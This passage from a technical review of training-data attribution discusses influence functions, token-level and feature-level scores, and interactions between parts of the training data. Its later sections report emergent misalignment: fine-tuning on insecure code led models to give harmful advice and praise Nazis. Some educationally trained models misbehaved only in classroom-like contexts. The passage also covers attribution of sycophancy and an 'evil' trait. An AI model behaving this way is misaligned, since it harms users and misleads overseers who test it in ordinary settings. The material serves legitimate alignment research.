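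Unlike the LDS, these correlations compare the final losses of different test examples within a run, so a simulator scores higher if it predicts which test examples are hard. The test runs differed in both the selection and the order of training examples. The results show that a simulator with α predicts training better, but they don't show how accurately it predicts the effect of a swap. Training on the same examples in several orders would test that.

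The rule also can't represent complementary documents. If neither of two examples on its own changes the starting loss, the simulated loss stays the same after both, in either order. Guu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their example, a model learns that Paris is in France, then that France is in Europe, and can then place Paris in Europe. A simulator would have to track more than the current loss to predict this.

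### Influence at different stages of training

Other methods give each example a score that can change over the course of training. Stagewise data attribution, which Lee, Smith and colleagues published in 2026, measures influence at successive stages of training instead of only at the end. Data value embedding, from 2025, estimates the effect of removing an example from one particular training step, given the order of the other data. Such scores can differ between early and late appearances of the same document, but they don't by themselves identify which earlier documents caused the difference.

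Timing may matter less than these methods suggest. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If the text contains A followed by B and then A again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. These heads develop quite suddenly during training. Chen and colleagues used influence functions, calculated over a single head's parameters, to find the training samples that contributed most to that head's behaviour. The highest-scoring samples were very repetitive and included XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings.

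Chen and colleagues then repeated part of the pretraining of four small language models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads during the period studied. Duplicating those samples made the heads develop sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had a negligible effect. High-influence samples from earlier or later in training also worked when they were moved into the period when the heads emerge.

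This is good evidence that additive scores can be useful in language models. Chen and colleagues chose a group by ranking its members individually, and the group had the predicted kind of effect. However, they didn't compare the size of that effect with the sum of the scores. Other results suggest redundancy in the data. Models trained with and without the influential samples eventually reached similar head scores, and induction heads still developed to some extent when the experimenters randomly excluded 95% of the samples during the period studied. The influential samples sped up the development of induction heads, but the rest of the corpus could evidently produce the same heads given more time.

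Results with artificial data also suggested redundancy. Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract patterns from the influential samples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised the head scores of all four models by 10% to 16%. In the smallest model, artificial samples worked better than the same number of influential natural ones up to 50,000 samples, but worse at 100,000. Chen and colleagues say this is probably because the programs had only a limited set of patterns to repeat.

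### Reweighting and rewriting influential examples

Later work by some of the same researchers was less encouraging. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether fine-tuned models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used influence functions to rank the fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on this behaviour in four models with one to seven billion parameters. They selected 2.5% of the examples from the top of the ranking ("helpful") or the bottom ("harmful"), and retrained each model with those examples deleted or given double weight, keeping the data in the same order.

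Deleting or upweighting influential examples often worked little better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes had the opposite of the predicted effect. But when Luo and colleagues kept the questions and rewrote the answers as refusals, the models declined more often. Rewriting them to answer the question had the opposite effect. Both changes had a larger effect when made to influential examples than to random ones.

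They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo2-7B. The table shows scores on one safety benchmark, WJB-Harmful, where higher is better. The unmodified model scored 0.792.

| Change to the selected examples | Helpful | Harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
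| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |

Rewriting clearly had more effect than reweighting, but selecting examples by influence didn't always help. Rewriting random examples to comply lowered this score almost as much as rewriting the helpful ones. On HarmBench, another benchmark, rewriting the helpful examples had a clear advantage, with a score of 0.416 compared with 0.631 for random ones. Rewriting to refuse also made the model worse on XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests.

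The gap between rewriting and reweighting can arise even if training examples don't interact. Rewriting an example is equivalent to deleting the original and adding a new one. If the original adds 0.1 to the outcome and the new version would add 2, then under an additive account, deletion changes the outcome by −0.1 and rewriting changes it by +1.9. Luo and colleagues found such a shift when they recalculated the influence scores with the rewritten answers. The scores rose sharply, and those of the harmful examples changed sign. Many of the selected questions were already close to the target behaviour, which may be why changing their answers had more effect than changing the answers to random questions.

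It is harder to explain why reweighting didn't follow the predictions. Redundancy could account for the weak effect of upweighting, since upweighting what the model has already learned adds little. But redundancy doesn't explain the deletion results well, because deleting examples that are redundant with one another should have more effect than their summed scores predict, as it did for copies in linear regression. Cancellation could shrink or reverse the effect, but Luo and colleagues didn't test for it.

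Error could also come from the influence calculation, which approximates the curvature of the loss and assumes that training has reached a minimum. The calculation predicts the probability of particular responses, whereas the evaluation counts how often the model declines. An example's effect may also change during training. In some models, rewriting the helpful examples had a large early effect that faded, while the effect of rewriting the harmful ones grew. Luo and colleagues also tried different weights and found no consistent relationship between the weight and the behaviour. Errors in the estimates or noise between runs seem more likely than interaction to be the main cause, though the experiments don't separate them.

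The success with induction heads doesn't contradict this. Chen and colleagues changed up to 10% of the data over a short period and measured one component of the model, for which they had calculated the scores directly. Influence estimates are less prone to error in that setting than over a whole fine-tuning run.

The four-condition design could help find the cause. An experimenter would divide the selected examples into two halves and train with both halves, without the first, without the second, and without either. If removing each half has about the effect that its scores predict, but the effect of removing both is not the sum of the two, the halves interact. If the predictions for the separate halves are wrong, the experimenter would next change the examples' weights by only 10% instead of deleting the examples. For a smooth training procedure, errors from interaction should shrink about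 a hundredfold, while the predicted effect shrinks tenfold. Any large relative error that remains would come from the influence estimates or from noise, and repeated runs could show which.

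## Attributing behaviour to tokens within a training example

Often only one sentence of a long document affects a behaviour. Several methods therefore divide a training example's score among its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and predicts. The parts of a document depend on one another even more than separate documents do, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it.

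### What a token score measures

A language model's loss on a sequence of T tokens is a sum of one loss per predicted token:

ℓ = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T, where ℓₜ = −log p(token t | all earlier tokens).

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and an influence function is linear in the training gradient, so the estimate splits exactly into token terms:

estimated effect of training on the sequence = −Σ (1/N) ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓₜ.

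Each term estimates the effect of training the model to predict token t in that context. This differs from the effect of having token t in the text, because token t is also part of the context for every later prediction.

In this example, the training sentence is "The guard dog is not friendly", and the outcome is the log-probability that the model continues "The guard dog is" with "friendly". The table gives hypothetical influence terms for each predicted word, with and without "not" in the sentence.

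| Predicted word | Full sentence | "not" deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The, guard, dog, is | 0 | 0 |
| not | −0.3 | (absent) |
| friendly | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Total | −0.1 | +1.0 |

Deleting "not" raises the total by 1.1, although its score of −0.3 suggests a rise of only 0.3. The other 0.8 comes from the term for "friendly", because without "not" the model trains on "friendly" in the same context that the test uses. Deleting a word with a score of zero can also change the total. Without "guard", the sentence would be about some other dog, and both later terms would change.

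The totals are 0 with neither word, −0.3 with only "not", +1.0 with only "friendly" and −0.1 with both, so the usual four-term formula gives an interaction of −0.1 + 0.3 − 1.0 + 0 = −0.8 between the two words. Influence estimates add up over separate documents but not over the words within one, because changing one word changes the gradients for others.

### Anthropic's token heatmaps

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) calculated influence for Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. They coloured the tokens in the most influential training sequences, each 512 tokens long, to show which phrases were responsible for the influence.

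Their heatmaps mainly split the gradient by position in the text, unlike the split above. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so its gradient is also a sum over positions. Each position's share depends on earlier tokens through the model's activations, and on later tokens through the errors that flow back from their predictions. In "President George Washington", the heatmap highlights "President" because the model predicts "George" from that position.

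Grosse and colleagues warned that these shares do not measure the influence of the tokens themselves. For example, if the model gathers information at punctuation marks, a comma could get a high score even if a word elsewhere in the sequence has more effect. They also found the sign of a token's score hard to interpret. They used the heatmaps to find the relevant part of a sequence, which is a reasonable use of a rough score.

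They also tried two scores based on erasing a token. They erased it as a prediction by removing its loss term, which gives the split by ℓₜ. They erased it as an input by setting its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) to zero, although they did not find this formulation satisfying. In a passage containing "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", "water" had the highest score as an input and "hydrogen" had the highest as a prediction. A single score per token can't show both roles. Methods can also disagree because they define token influence differently. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) gives this as the probable reason its results differ from EK-FAC's.

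In the most informative experiment on parts of a text, Grosse and colleagues estimated how training on various invented sentences would affect a model's ability to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with "Zorald Pfaff". Sentences with the description before the name had high influence, whatever the exact wording. Without the name, the influence was close to zero. When the name came first, the influence was much lower, and removing the description then made almost no difference.

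The description and the name are therefore complementary in one order but barely interact in the other. A fixed score for each phrase can't represent this dependence on order. However, the figures are influence estimates, and Grosse and colleagues did not train models on the sentences to confirm them.

### Routing influence through features

*Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan, 2026) objects that token scores implicitly assume that tokens are independent. Tokens in real text are strongly correlated, so a token's score also includes the effects of its neighbours. This is a fair criticism of how people read the scores, but splitting the loss by token doesn't require independence. The probability of a sequence is always the product of each token's probability given the earlier ones, so the loss is a sum over tokens even when they are strongly correlated.

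Their alternative is to calculate influence for features inside the model and then trace the features back to tokens:

1. Fine-tune a model with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions.
2. Insert a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at a middle layer. An SAE rewrites the layer's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once, and reconstructs the activations from them.
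3. For each test question, keep the 1% to 10% of training examples whose gradients are most similar to the question's gradient.
4. Score each feature of a training example by its contribution to the example's influence.
5. Colour the example's tokens according to how strongly they activate the high-scoring features.

For step 4, let r be the list of feature activations on the training example, and let P(r) be the example's influence on the test question through the weights after the SAE. Feature j gets the score

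rⱼ × ∂P/∂rⱼ.

One backward pass gives the scores for all features. For a Llama model, this cut the time for each pair of training and test examples from about 40 seconds to 2.2 seconds.

The features are much less correlated than the tokens. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, 98.7% of feature pairs from an SAE with 16,384 features had an absolute correlation below 0.1, compared with 64.9% for the text embeddings. The share was 75.4% for an SAE with 2,048 features, the size Yu and colleagues used in their OpenBookQA influence experiments to save computation and make the heatmaps readable.

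Low correlation doesn't prevent interaction, though, just as documents sampled independently can still interact. Suppose two features both have an activation of 1.

| Example's influence P | Score of each feature | Sum of scores | Actual P |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁r₂ (needs both) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂ (either is enough) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These are the same errors that leave-one-out scores make for complementary and redundant documents. Yu and colleagues also derive an exact split, which averages the derivative as all the activations rise together from zero. It gives each feature ½ in both cases, so, like Shapley values, it can't distinguish the two cases. They use the first version because the exact one takes too much computation.

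The last step, mapping features back to tokens, may also highlight the wrong word, because an activation at one position already contains information from earlier tokens. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmaps are projections and can blur the roles of correlated tokens. Features may well be easier to interpret than tokens, but using them only moves the interaction problem elsewhere in the model.

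Their tests show that the influence scores identify features the model uses. Switching off the highest-scoring features while the model answered questions had a larger effect than switching off features chosen by activation strength, by frequency or at random. With the SAE at layer 10 of the Llama model, switching off the 50 highest-scoring features changed 65% of the answers on OpenBookQA, and switching off 100 changed 96%. Keeping only the highest-scoring features also preserved more correct answers than keeping the same number chosen in the other ways.

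But Yu and colleagues ran these tests on a finished model without retraining it. A feature can be essential for answering a question even if the training example under study contributed little to that feature. The tests therefore support the claim that the features matter to the answer, but provide little evidence about which training tokens led the model to give it.

### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

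Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the outcome and keep whole examples as units. Influence on one particular response tends to favour training examples that share its words, even if the analyst cares about a broader trait such as sycophancy. They therefore choose a direction v in the model's activations that represents the trait, and use

f = v · (activations on the test text)

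as the outcome in the influence function. The direction can come from a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, or from an SAE feature.

Vector Filter, a much faster version, skips the gradients and scores each training example by v · (activations on that example). It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. A third method, Projection Difference, measures how much further the training answer moves the activations along v than the model's own answer does. It took 142 seconds.

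Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in arithmetic problems. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom of the ranking, retrained the model, and had another language model rate the retrained model's answers from 0 to 100 for traits such as "evil". For the "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Projection Difference was better for sycophancy on two of them. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data.

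Training on the full insecure-code mixture gave an evil score of about 1, but training on only the small share of examples with the most influence gave a score about ten times as high. The harmless examples in the full mixture may have counteracted the harmful ones, although the two runs also differed in the amount of training.

Kowal and colleagues also grouped training examples that activate the same SAE feature and compared the groups' total influence. For a response about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms and tax relief highly, while Concept Influence ranked groups about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highly. Removing the groups that Concept Influence ranked highest also reduced the evil trait more. But a group's score is still the sum of its members' scores, and the experiments test only the ranking.

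On OASST1, a real collection of conversations with assistants, fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This suggests that most of the dataset was redundant for the instruction benchmark.

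### The same code with a different request

Experiments on emergent misalignment provide a test of whether two parts of an example interact. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful advice and praised Nazis in answers unrelated to code.

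They also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The table shows the results on ordinary questions that Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

| Request | Code in the answer | Misaligned answers |
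|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Secure | About 0 |
| Ordinary | Insecure | 20% |
| Educational | Insecure | About 0 |
| Educational | Secure | Not among the datasets |

Fine-tuning for chat usually applies the loss only to the assistant's answer, so every term in the token split belongs to the answer and none to the request. Since the answers are identical in the two insecure datasets, fixed scores for the code tokens would have to add up to 20 percentage points in one dataset and 0 in the other. Scores recalculated for each dataset could differ, because the request changes the gradients, but scores from one dataset can't be used for the other.

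An analyst could also score the request, giving +20 points to insecure code and −20 to the educational request. The missing combination would then have a misalignment rate of −20%, which is impossible. Even without measuring that combination, we know that the interaction is about −20 points or lower.

On the log-odds scale, the evidence is less decisive. If "about 0" means 0.1%, an additive model predicts that an educational request with secure code would produce one misaligned answer in about 250,000. Sampling a few hundred answers could not rule out that prediction.

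In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding any text at all would have the same effect as an educational request. They added different system prompts to the same insecure-code examples and left the prompts out at test time. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misalignment, as did a longer prompt describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors. A placebo with nearly the same wording as the longer prompt, but no mention of errors, did not work. The meaning of the added text therefore matters. Small changes can matter too, as "You are evil" was much less effective than "You are malicious".

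How the request and the code interact also depends on the outcome being measured. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with educational requests still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original examples, so the request had little effect on what the models learned about coding. But it had a large effect on how they behaved elsewhere. A high score for the code tokens could therefore be correct for insecure coding and badly wrong for behaviour outside coding.

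They suggest that a suitable prompt makes the answer less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model's general behaviour to change. This fits the token formula, because an educational request makes insecure code more probable and so changes the gradients of the code tokens. Deleting "not" from the sentence about the guard dog works by the same mechanism.

However, training on the code with an educational request can still produce misalignment that depends on context. When Dubiński and colleagues put test questions in a classroom setting, GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but they almost never did so on ordinary questions. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers in either case. The effect was much weaker for GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

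### Checks on a span of text

Researchers can test whether a span matters by editing it, retraining the model and comparing the outcomes. The choice of edit determines what the comparison measures.

| Edit | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Mask the loss on the span but keep the text | The effect of training the model to predict the span |
| Delete the span | Its effect both as a prediction and as context, plus any effect of the shorter text |
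| Replace it with neutral text of similar length | The effect of its content compared with that replacement |
| Move it elsewhere in the example | The effect of its position |

Masking a token's loss is the right test of a score based on ℓₜ. In the guard-dog example, masking the loss on "not" raises the total by 0.3, as its score predicts, while deleting the word raises it by 1.1. A large difference between the effects of the two edits suggests that the span matters as context. If the training code averages the loss over tokens, both edits give the remaining tokens more weight, so the experimenter should keep the original divisor.

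Masking a span's loss tests nothing if the span already has no loss, as is usually the case for a user's request. Replacing the span is then the better check. The placebo prompt shows how close the replacement should be to the original, and the difference between "evil" and "malicious" is a reason to try several replacements.

An experimenter can test whether two spans interact by using the four-condition design with replacement text as the filler. For the insecure-code experiment, this means adding a condition that pairs secure code with an educational request. The log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers would be a better outcome measure than the frequency of misaligned answers, because three of the four frequencies may be too close to zero to compare.

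Editing one example among thousands will usually have less effect than changing the random seed, so making the same kind of edit to every similar example, as in the educational dataset, is more practical. Before retraining, an analyst can recalculate the influence of the edited text, as Grosse and colleagues did with invented sentences. This quickly finds spans worth testing by retraining, but it can't confirm the result because it relies on the same approximation as the original calculation.

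The evaluation should include both ordinary questions and prompts that resemble the training examples. The educational GPT-4.1 models would have looked almost the same as models trained on secure code if they had been tested only on ordinary questions.
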